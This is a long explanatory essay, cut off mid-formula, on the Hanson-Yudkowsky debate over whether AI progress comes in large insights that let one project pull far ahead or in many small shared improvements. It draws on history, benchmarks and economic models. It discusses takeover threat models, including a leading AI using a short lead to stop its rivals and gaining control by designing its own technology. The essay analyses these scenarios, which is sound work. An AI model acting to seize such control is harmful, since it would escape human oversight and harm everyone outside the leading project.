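# Large Advances or Steady Improvement: How AI Progress Arrives and Who Gains from It

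## How AI advances arrive and who gains: two separate questions

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from better model designs, better training methods, more data and more computing power. Researchers and economists disagree about whether most of it comes from a few large advances or many small ones. They also disagree about who benefits: one leading project, a group of close competitors, or the wider economy. In June 2011, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the matter at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion, as Hanson worded it in *Debating Yudkowsky* on the blog Overcoming Bias, was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of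 their new world". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which an AI that surpasses people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still.

Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against it. Support fell from 45 people before the debate to 32 afterwards, and opposition fell from 40 to 33, mostly because people became undecided. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific, and Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such events, so the vote is weak evidence of who was right.

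The motion's wording is more useful than the vote because it concerns the share of the gains that first movers end up with, which can be compared with past cases. In the debate transcript, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson described how earlier first movers had fared. He said about half the gains from farming went to the first farmers, who spread into new territory, and half to neighbours who copied them. Edinburgh had an early advantage in the industrial revolution but came nowhere near running the world. A vote for the motion meant that the first movers in AI would do much better than these earlier ones.

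The dispute began in a series of posts between June and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog the two men then shared. In November, Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe such a plan, and then why a small AI team with the same plan deserved more belief. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign itself has no good precedent among companies. They agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the exchange for the book, wrote that they differed mainly on how likely a single hand-written AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put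 the probability below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. Neither had persuaded the other by 2011, when they debated the same question in person at Jane Street.

### Lumpy, fast and concentrated

Arguments of this kind mix three claims about progress. Lumpiness is how much of total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Speed is how quickly total capability grows, whoever holds it. Concentration is how much of the gain ends up with one project. In a 2013 post on Econlib, an economics site, the writer mixed these claims by siding with Hanson and expecting any superintelligence to come in a "gradual and decentralized manner" rather than in a sudden rise with a dramatic first-mover advantage. Those two options leave out progress that is gradual and centralised, and progress that is sudden and shared.

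Farming is a nearly pure example of a lumpy advance. In the debate, Yudkowsky described it as one master trick, growing plants, followed by the skills for growing particular ones. It took thousands of years to spread, and the neighbours who copied it shared in the gain. The example is imperfect because Hanson counts farming among the three events that raised the world's growth rate a hundredfold or more. Growth under farming was fast compared with hunting, though very slow compared with industry.

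Computer chips show speed without the rest. At the original pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, hardware efficiency improves about 11-fold in seven years, by the reckoning of Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Manufacturers kept up that kind of pace through a long series of refinements and sold the results to anyone who could pay. (Making the most advanced chips has itself become a concentrated business. The example holds for cheap computing, which nearly everyone got.)

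Microsoft's Windows is an example of concentration without large advances. It held most of the desktop market for decades while improving in modest steps, because people wanted the system their colleagues used and programmers wrote for the system with the most users. In 2008, Hanson listed 15 factors that decide how far the best firm in a market outperforms its rivals, including network effects like these, information leaks, shared standards, legal barriers and unequal resources. "Lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, is one of the 15.

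The claims do affect one another. If only one insight matters, one team may well have it while nobody else does, but if sixty matter, two teams may each hold thirty that the other lacks, and neither is far ahead. Speed is less closely connected to who gains. A member of the Jane Street audience asked whether going quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local outcome more likely, meaning one where growth is concentrated in a single project that outpaces everyone else. Both speakers said yes, provided that every other speed stayed the same. Hanson then described a case in which improvements of 1% arrive every day and everybody shares them, which compounds to a nearly 38-fold gain in a year without putting anyone ahead.

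Hanson expected machine intelligence to come from whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. Who gains from emulation could depend on the price of computing when it first works. If emulations run twenty times faster than people, but no team can run them more cheaply than any other, the economy grows much faster and growth stays global, meaning that it is shared across many projects. But Hanson conceded that emulation has a sharp threshold, because an almost-correct model of a brain does not work at all. If computing were already cheap when the first team got its model right, that team could run a great many copies at once and might get far ahead of the others.

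### What an AI advance consists of

Hernandez and Brown attribute AI progress to algorithmic innovation, data and computing power. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, illustrates each of these. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it at Google in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a system for translating between languages.

A transformer is a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers that training sets to useful values. The architecture is the plan of that calculation. Before 2017, the leading translation models were mostly recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence word by word and each step needed the result of the one before. Vaswani and colleagues replaced recurrence with a mechanism called attention. For each word or word fragment, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value.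 It multiplies the word's query by the keys of the words around it to get match scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. When the model processes a pronoun, it can therefore use information directly from a noun twenty words away. The hardware can also process all the positions in a sentence at once during training, which makes training much faster.

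The training data were about 4.5 million pairs of sentences with the same meaning in English and German, and 36 million in English and French. In the training procedure, the team fed the model these pairs in batches and adjusted its numbers after each batch using a standard rule called Adam. The adjustments got larger over the first 4,000 steps and smaller after that. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The smaller transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which took twelve hours on eight graphics processors. The larger one needed 2.3 × 10¹⁹, which took three and a half days.

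Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use "algorithm" to cover the architecture, the training procedure and the choice of how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. A new schedule for the size of the adjustments made to a model during training is an algorithmic advance, just as the transformer is. This definition can affect how lumpy progress looks, because someone who counts only architectures will find a handful of big changes, while someone who counts every algorithmic change will find hundreds.

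Comparing such different advances requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some score and a new method needs 100, the gain is 300/100, or 3x.

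Davidson and colleagues started from the improved model, which is often easier in practice. They took the score of a model trained with the improvement and compute C, estimated the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to reach that score, and divided C′ by C. Hernandez and Brown had used the underlying idea in 2020, when they found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, took 44 times less compute by 2019.

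The figures that Vaswani and colleagues reported allow a rough estimate of how much compute the transformer saved. On English-to-German translation, their smaller model scored 27.3 on BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality. The best earlier single model in their comparison scored 26.03 and used 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about six times as much compute. The best earlier ensemble, which combined several models, scored 26.36 with about 23 times as much. Since the transformer beat both, the saving at equal quality was presumably larger than these ratios, if the older teams had used their compute well. But on English-to-French, the smaller transformer scored below every earlier model in the comparison, so the estimate works only for the larger one, which beat the best earlier single model with about a fifth of the compute.

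A compute-equivalent gain is always measured on a particular test against a particular older method. Davidson and colleagues add that a 5x gain on one benchmark may be worth less overall than five times the compute, because many improvements help with a narrow range of tasks while extra training helps with most tasks. Gains are also hard to estimate because developers often do not publish what data they trained on, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges that its estimates cannot correct for differences in data between models.

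The gain from an improvement can also change with the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with the compute used. Suppose a published method gives a 3x gain on a university's compute budget and a 30x gain on the largest laboratory's. Everyone can read the paper, but the laboratory gets ten times the benefit. A scale-dependent improvement can therefore concentrate gains even when nothing is kept secret.

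### Three ways of dividing the gains

The question of who gains from AI has several versions, and answering one does not answer the others. The 2011 motion was about the leader, meaning the project at the frontier of capability, and the laggards behind it. Much of the writing on AI and the economy is about how the gains divide between the companies that develop AI and the people and firms that use it. Governments tend to care how the gains divide between countries.

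Suppose a year of AI progress is worth $100 billion. Competition keeps prices low, so users get $80 billion in cheaper or better services and developers keep $20 billion, of which the leader takes $12 billion. The leader then has 60% of developers' earnings but 12% of the total gains. If all the developers are in one country, along with users who receive $30 billion of the benefit, that country has half of the total gains. This outcome can accurately be described as concentrated or widely shared, depending on which share is measured.

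The industrial revolution had something of this pattern. Hanson noted that Edinburgh did not take a commanding share, whereas northern Europe as a whole came much closer to taking over the world. Money is also only part of what is at stake between a leader and its laggards, and the motion was about control. If a laggard needs a few months to reach what the leader can already do, that delay might matter a great deal for power even if it matters little for profits.

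Four positions on these questions have been the most influential. Yudkowsky holds that a few deep insights into how intelligence works could quickly put one project too far ahead for the rest of the world to catch up. Hanson holds that broad ability accumulates from many small improvements that leak between projects, so even very fast growth would be widely shared. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who expects growth to become extremely fast without a sudden jump, because very powerful AI will transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold that the slow work of putting AI to use in firms, professions and public bodies will determine who gains from it and when.

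## The case that a few large insights could put one project far ahead

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that nobody has yet discovered some of the most important facts about how to build a general thinker. These insights would improve thinking about almost any subject, rather than skill at one subject such as chess. A project that finds one builds an AI around it, and the AI helps search for the next. If the AI searches better than the people who built it, each insight brings the next one sooner, and an intelligence explosion begins. Rivals would have to learn what the leader had found, rebuild their own systems and start the same process, and by then the leader would have found more.

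In 2008, Hanson tested this idea against the career of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. He was years ahead of nearly everyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In a comment reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's project and a self-improving AI partly to "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability to produce. An AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer, while a better text editor saves an engineer some time but leaves the engineer's brain unchanged.

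Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described several ways an intelligence explosion might begin. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough. A collection of self-modifying programs might start a run of improvements that continues, after several earlier runs had stopped. Or someone with money might run a reasonable existing method on far more hardware than anyone had tried. Only the first requires a large human insight, so his view differs slightly from the claim that progress is lumpy.

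He expects most of the gain to come from better algorithms, because an AI can change its own code without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He points out that if gains can be reinvested, an investment returning 1.001-fold every hour is far better than one returning 100-fold in a year. The hourly investment compounds to about 6,300-fold over the year. His median guess was that self-improvement needs an AI much better than a program that optimises other programs, but well short of many fast copies of an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann. He was very unsure how long the process would take, and gave a range from seconds to years.

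### Why rivals would not catch up

Whether large insights put one project far ahead also depends on whether others can copy them. Yudkowsky himself noted that if knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should pull further and further ahead, which does not happen. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had worked out. Early humans, by contrast, did pull ahead of chimpanzees, because their improvements were genetic and the genes did not cross into the other species.

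Growth in AI is most likely to be local, as it is among species, if there are few leading projects, if they keep their research secret, and if their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless in another. It is most likely to be global, as it is among countries, if there are many projects with similar designs, and if a project earns more by selling an improvement than by keeping it to itself.

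Very fast growth could outweigh all of these. Suppose the nearest rival is seven days behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 3% ahead, which hardly matters. If capability doubles every day, the same seven days make the leader 128 times as capable. The rival will reach that level a week later unless the leader uses the week to stop it, which Yudkowsky thought a leading AI could do. Such a leader would also have little reason to sell its discovery, since using it alone for a week might be worth more than any rival could pay.

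Yudkowsky leaned towards the local outcome mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be this large. He was less sure about the rest. Chess programmers had made faster progress once they shared their code, and he wrote that this and Hanson's arguments had shifted him significantly towards taking the global outcome seriously.

### Human minds and the history of science

Hanson thought the dispute was mainly about how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into general thinking are. He set aside the advantages that any AI has over a biological brain, such as fast chips and editable code, because every project would share them. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given at Jane Street for expecting large insights, and answered each on the blog Overcoming Bias. Two of the reasons are about chimpanzees and need a longer discussion. The other four are about differences between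 people, human errors, the invention of science and the habits of AI researchers.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a common IQ factor. It could mean that some general feature of a brain improves all its thinking. Hanson replied that the pattern could equally come from people with different talents having children together, from abilities that support one another, or from an overall resource in brain chemistry. None of these requires clever people to have brains of a different design. Hanson's reply succeeds, because we can learn little about untried brain designs from differences among people whose brains share much the same design. The example of von Neumann supports a narrower point that Yudkowsky made in 2013, that large gains in output do not always need much more hardware. Von Neumann was far more than twice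 as productive as an average person, but his brain was less than twice as large.

Yudkowsky's next reason was that people reason badly in many specific ways. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and most fail the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a simple rule, even though their brains have about 100 trillion processing elements. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it isn't clear these errors do people much harm in ordinary decisions. He added that cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable without any new insight. Hanson is right that these errors don't show where improvement will come from, but his reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point that they show room for improvement above the human level.

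The invention of science looks like a large insight into thinking, because one set of methods brought progress in many fields. Hanson argued that science required no change to anyone's brain, and this point rules out treating science as evidence about brain design. He also argued that people had probably tried similar methods many times before, in communities too small for the methods to work. That is a guess, and if it is wrong, science would still be an example of a general method of thinking that people could have adopted much earlier than they did.

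The last of these reasons was that researchers trying to build general AI concentrated on architecture and shared little accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that they were a small group, that the vast majority of AI researchers worked on small improvements, and that universities discourage the big team projects needed to put a lot of knowledge into one system. This reply also succeeds, because researchers' choices of project show what they believe will be productive, and they may be wrong.

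### Humans and chimpanzees

The chimpanzee comparison is the most important of the six reasons because it is a real case of one group leaving its nearest relatives far behind. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have most of the same structures. Yudkowsky infers that the difference in ability comes mostly from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, and that a modest change in design can therefore have an enormous effect.

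He also argues from the course of evolution that the improvements did not get harder to find. Natural selection did not need ten times as long for each new step in intelligence, even though it works by blind mutation. He then points to the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would have kept the saving from a mutation that let the brain do the same work with 19%, and the brain would have shrunk. Over millions of years it grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

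This evidence has limits, and Yudkowsky states some of them himself. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests the pressure for bigger brains had weakened by then. Survival and reproduction are also a poor measure of thinking ability, since von Neumann had only one child.

Hanson explains the human lead by culture. People had language, free hands and wide ranges, so they could pass on more of what they learned and had more use for it. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough such advantages, and then it brings a great deal. Chimpanzees never reached that point and could neither copy humans nor trade with them. If this is right, humans gained their lead by crossing a threshold once, and an AI built today starts past that threshold, as everyone else does.

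Yudkowsky argued both sides of the objection in 2013. He first answered that culture needs a mind that can absorb it. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra even in a million years. He then argued that humans may be only just over that threshold, since AIs could copy themselves and exchange complete skills, whereas people spend years teaching each other. Against this, the first 1% of sharing might matter more than the other 99%, in which case better sharing would add little. But the printing press improved sharing long after speech and writing, and the gains that followed seem to have been larger than the earlier ones.

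Neither side wins this exchange outright. Hanson's account shows that the human lead does not require a large insight into thinking, but the printing press counts against his claim that the gain comes only once. His account also includes a threshold that gives a huge advantage to whoever crosses it, which is a kind of lumpy progress.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society. Hanson replied that people with low IQs cannot either, and that nobody thinks they lack some special piece of brain design. He added that chimpanzees do not even do simple jobs that are well within their abilities, because few animals will take orders. This is the weakest of his six replies, since unwillingness to take orders explains why chimpanzees do not do simple jobs, but not why a willing chimpanzee could not do physics.

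The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to competition between AI projects. A rival laboratory can learn from the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers and studying its products, whereas chimpanzees could not read about human brains and change their own.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky found what he considered new evidence in AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. According to *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), AlphaGo Zero replaced these with a single network and learned by playing against itself, without human games or hand-written knowledge of Go. It used four of Google's specialised chips, surpassed every human player after three days, and became the strongest version yet.

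Yudkowsky concluded that the program got better when its designers threw away all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. As he read Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent sudden gains, and a single laboratory was not supposed to get far ahead without parts made by many other companies. He also noted that computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human ability in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

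Hanson replied that one large advance in AI should not much change anyone's estimate of how lumpy AI progress is, just as one unusually large earthquake should not much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier response to progress in Go, he had granted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but held that such cases are rare.

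How much one event should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 10 that AI progress is unusually lumpy, and thinks an advance like AlphaGo Zero has a 20% chance of appearing in a given year if progress is lumpy and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing one such advance moves the odds to 1 to 5, and seeing a second the next year moves them to 2 to 5. That is a real change, but the person would still think that progress probably isn't unusually lumpy. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, so the result surprised him too.

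Hanson's better answer was that Go is a narrow task. Computer scientists have found many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. His claim was about systems that can do as many different things as the world economy does. Go has fixed rules, complete information and an unlimited supply of practice games, and most work has none of these. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system but noted that people had still taken centuries to learn to play it well.

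The size of AlphaGo's jump is also in dispute. In a published discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating it. He asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of the quality of chess programs over time. Yudkowsky himself said that others could not quickly copy AlphaGo because Google had special chips, DeepMind had unusual expertise, or both. Better chips are a resource advantage, which can put a project ahead without any large insight.

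AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple design can make a large store of human knowledge unnecessary in a narrow field, but much weaker evidence that one project could do this in every field at once.

### A method nobody has found yet

Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, do not fit Yudkowsky's original picture well, since they need vast computing power and several companies build them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a typical older scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power. He still expects something like this, but doubts that language models will reach that level of ability. He expects the decisive advance to be a different learning method, closer to the one the human brain uses.

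One objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that when the potential profits are extreme, sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, show that people can overlook a simple and valuable idea for a long time. But anyone who sees a wheeled suitcase can copy it, and his case depends on a discovery that stays with its discoverer for at least a few months.

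Byrnes also argues that a new method would improve quickly once it began to work. Progress would be slow only if something held the method back after it was already doing impressive things, and kept holding it back through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He writes that he can't see what that would be. If researchers got stuck, they could turn to a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would become much easier to use once people understood the brain's overall plan.

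A commenter answered that efficiency is the likely obstacle. The first working version of a new method might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and reducing that would take time. Whoever owned the most hardware would then have an advantage, even if a small team had made the discovery. A method that needed little compute from the start would let the small team go further alone, but it would also let anyone who learned the secret catch up without buying a data centre. Byrnes's scenario therefore depends on the team improving the method faster than knowledge of it spreads.

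Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the current period of AI with AlexNet in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, also thinks new ideas will matter more from now on. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies got better results mainly by making models and training runs bigger. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). Unlike Byrnes, he expects this research to involve big computers. If new ideas need them, only the few projects that can afford such machines can use the ideas. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $3 billion and disclosed almost nothing about its methods.

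Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, founded AMI Labs to build world models, systems that learn how events follow from actions. While a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, LeCun's design, JEPA, predicts a compressed version of its input, so it can ignore details that don't matter. At Meta, a robot using a JEPA model moved objects it had never seen before. Other start-ups are betting on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

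Above all, these researchers want a system that learns from less experience. A teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. This gap suggests that better learning methods exist, since the brain uses one, but that method may not be a single insight. Transformer also reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that Google DeepMind is working on world models too. A start-up that got world models to work might therefore have a much larger rival close behind.

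### One new design on a common test

Pathway, a company that calls its design "post-transformer", has published results that can be compared with those of frontier models. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested their system on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and its answer has to be exactly right.

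Most transformer-based reasoning models work through a problem by writing out intermediate steps as text. BDH-CQ does this intermediate work in numbers and writes only the answer. As it reads each example, it updates a memory, S, while the values it learned in training stay fixed. It then combines the memory with the new grid to form a workspace, H, and revises the workspace a set number of times. Each revision uses the current workspace and the finished memory, so the rule has the form H(next) = F(H, S). Thinking longer adds rounds of revision but no intermediate text to store.

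BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It solved 118 of 400 public puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts at each. Engdahl and colleagues estimate that each puzzle cost $0.0007, based on 0.85 seconds of one graphics processor's time. They compare this with the cheapest setting of OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut in July 2026.

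The best models score far higher. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | $0.0007 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest setting) | 34.2% | about $0.008 after the price cut |
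| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Gemini costs about 740 times as much as BDH-CQ and solves more than three times as many puzzles. (The comparison is rough, because ARC Prize normally verifies scores on puzzles that it keeps private.) BDH-CQ is remarkably cheap for what it does, but Pathway trained it on puzzles of this kind, while Gemini and Luna can also write software and answer questions about law. Some of the saving must come from BDH-CQ's narrower job. To find out how much comes from its design, someone would have to train a transformer of the same size on the same puzzles.

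The system's mistakes are also evidence about whether Pathway has found something general. Engdahl and colleagues showed it how to sort rows of two to four coloured bars by height, then tested it on longer rows. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but got 29 of 36 answers right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate trial with eight bars, adding one example of that length, which a person who understood sorting would not need, raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24.

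Pathway describes the overall design but keeps the exact update rules secret, and secrecy is one of the conditions that would help a leader stay ahead. Outsiders have still been able to check the score. Co-authors from other institutions carried out the audit that the paper calls independent, but Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* (2026) reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, also replicated the result. Pathway plans to build a version with 600 billion adjustable numbers, 4,000 times as many as the present one. If the cost advantage held at that size and on other kinds of task, BDH-CQ would begin to resemble the advance that Byrnes expects.

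### What this view predicts

If Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right, the project that takes the lead may have had little computing power, revenue or public attention shortly beforehand. Its advantage would appear in many unrelated subjects at once, because the insight would be about thinking in general. Competitors might notice an important advance and still be unable to catch up in time. Hanson rejects this because he thinks broad ability needs a huge amount of detailed knowledge, which no small team could gather faster than the rest of the world combined.

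The view also predicts that the world will look fairly ordinary until shortly before the change. Christiano, by contrast, expects the leader to compete against rivals who already have very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a sudden rise in capability would give a project control without the slow work of putting that capability to use. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to avoid much of that work by designing new technology and building what it needs.

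His side would have strong evidence if a team with a small fraction of the frontier's compute matched the best models on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, using a design that well-funded rivals could not reproduce for many months. If rivals copied the design within weeks, that would support his belief in large insights but count against his belief that one project could keep the gains.

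## The case that many small improvements spread gains widely

Hanson expects AI projects to copy one another routinely, because he thinks no single discovery will be large enough to give its finder a lead that others can't close. After the 2011 Jane Street debate, he gave five reasons on Overcoming Bias for thinking that powerful insights into a mind's architecture, as opposed to its knowledge, are rare.

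He began with research on innovation, which attributes most of the value of new technology to many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones before they work. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would be about as widely useful as an innovation can be.

Hanson uses a tractor to make this argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor can have thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement to one of them usually improves the tractor only a little. If a job takes 100 hours, divided equally among 20 parts of a system, making one part ten times faster saves four and a half hours. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes published by a grant-making organisation, Hanson applies this to the brain. He thinks the brain has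 many modules with different structures, and that a single task may use several of them.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought a few insights might matter more than this if they were insights into learning. The finished AI could be very complicated, but a small set of learning methods might have produced all the complication, so improving those methods would improve every part at once. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2016, because training language models on one task, predicting the next piece of text, gives them some ability in law, programming and translation. The tractor comparison works only if AI developers have to improve the parts separately.

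Hanson also argues from history that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but made that capacity grow faster, as farming and industry later did. He infers that all three changes gave people better ways to spread innovations, so any improvement in brain design must have helped mainly in this way. This is a reasonable account of what happened, but it can't rule out useful designs that evolution never tried.

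He also reports that older AI researchers commonly think new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. That may be true, but a rearrangement can still be important. The transformer was one, since earlier translation models had already combined attention with recurrence.

Hanson's fourth reason is the experience of Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because a system that knows more can learn faster. He then built CYC, which had a large store of knowledge, but Hanson admitted that it still did not learn fast. Language models have since supported half of Lenat's conclusion, because they needed an enormous amount of knowledge. But they got it by applying a general learning method to text, whereas Lenat's team wrote much of CYC's knowledge by hand.

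The last reason is that most AI successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Hanson gave new architecture only a little of the credit for recent successes, and more to combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. This fits the following decade well, when companies improved their models largely by making them bigger. But it is weaker evidence that gains will be shared, because a project can own most of the hardware just as it can own an insight.

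Hanson concluded that superintelligent machines will exist and will owe most of their ability to accumulated knowledge and computing power, and little to new architecture. A reader of the post objected that small insights could still give one project a large lead, because the first machine to outdo the best human researcher might have 10 or 100 times as many useful ideas a week. To answer this, Hanson would have to argue that other projects would get those ideas too, or would have enough of their own.

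### Why separate projects would trade and copy

Hanson compares an AI project to a firm. Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy, because an innovation in one industry is usually of little use in most others. He expects intelligence to be divided in a similar way, so an AI with a new insight in one area would still need others for what they do better.

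At Jane Street, he used programming languages to explain why isolation slows improvement. A language with many users improves faster because more people can work on it. A firm that writes its own language can fit it exactly to its needs, but has fewer people to improve it. He then imagined many AI projects in separate basements, each finding small improvements and sharing them with the rest.

If 100 projects each find a different 1% improvement every month and they all share, every project's system gets 2.7 times better in a month. A project that neither shares nor copies gets 1% better. To keep up, it would have to find improvements 100 times as fast, as the reader's 100H machine would.

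A project can keep its own discoveries private and still use what others publish, though. Yudkowsky expected the builders of the first capable AI, a one-of-a-kind prototype, to do this. He told the audience that his institute planned to do the same and hoped everyone else would publish. In the example, such a project would gain only 1% a month on the others, because 99 of the 100 improvements are public. If it made half of all the discoveries, its lead would grow by a factor of 1.6 every month. Secrecy therefore matters most when one project already does a large share of the research.

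Hanson expected trade to make secrecy harder. The first car makers had no existing system to fit their cars to, but a mature car industry has suppliers, filling stations and repair shops that depend on shared standards. He thought a large economy of intelligent machines would need standards too. Projects would then buy parts from one another, and some of a successful project's gains would go to its suppliers.

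Hanson also pointed out that firms often accept leaks on purpose. A software company that locates in Silicon Valley knows that departing employees will take its secrets to other firms, and that it will learn other firms' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this is a side effect of where people work, not a deliberate exchange. He knew of no group of leading companies that traded research and kept it from everybody else. The distinction matters less than Yudkowsky suggested, since a laggard that learns a secret from a new employee catches up whether or not anyone meant to trade. Hanson made an exception for war, when he thought a country would be wise to keep a technology with strong military uses to itself.

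Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, compares this dispute with an older one. Marx and Engels predicted that each industry would end up with one main monopolist, and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms running everything. Some industries did become very concentrated, but the economy as a whole did not. The comparison holds for AI only if AI stays divided into many specialised services, since a single system that did most jobs well could monopolise many industries at once.

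### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson believes in shared growth, but he does not expect growth to be slow. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he studied world output over two million years and concluded that the economy might soon start doubling every few weeks.

No one recorded world output for most of that time. The economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population, which works because people lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago. His earliest population figures came from a single forty-year-old source, so Hanson replaced them with newer estimates based partly on genetics. These put the population at about 10,000 two million years ago and half a million by around 750,000 BC. The finished series had 54 data points.

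Hanson then tried to describe the series as a few modes of growth, each with a constant doubling time. He first added four exponential curves together. The sum differed from the data by 1.8% on average, but one curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched nothing recognisable in history. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to fit.

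He therefore combined the modes with a formula that lets each change be sudden or gradual. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

The number a measures how far the new mode replaces the old one. When a is 1, the two add up. When a is above 1, they are substitutes and the change is sharper. When a is below 1, they are complements, so each makes the other more productive, and the change is slower.

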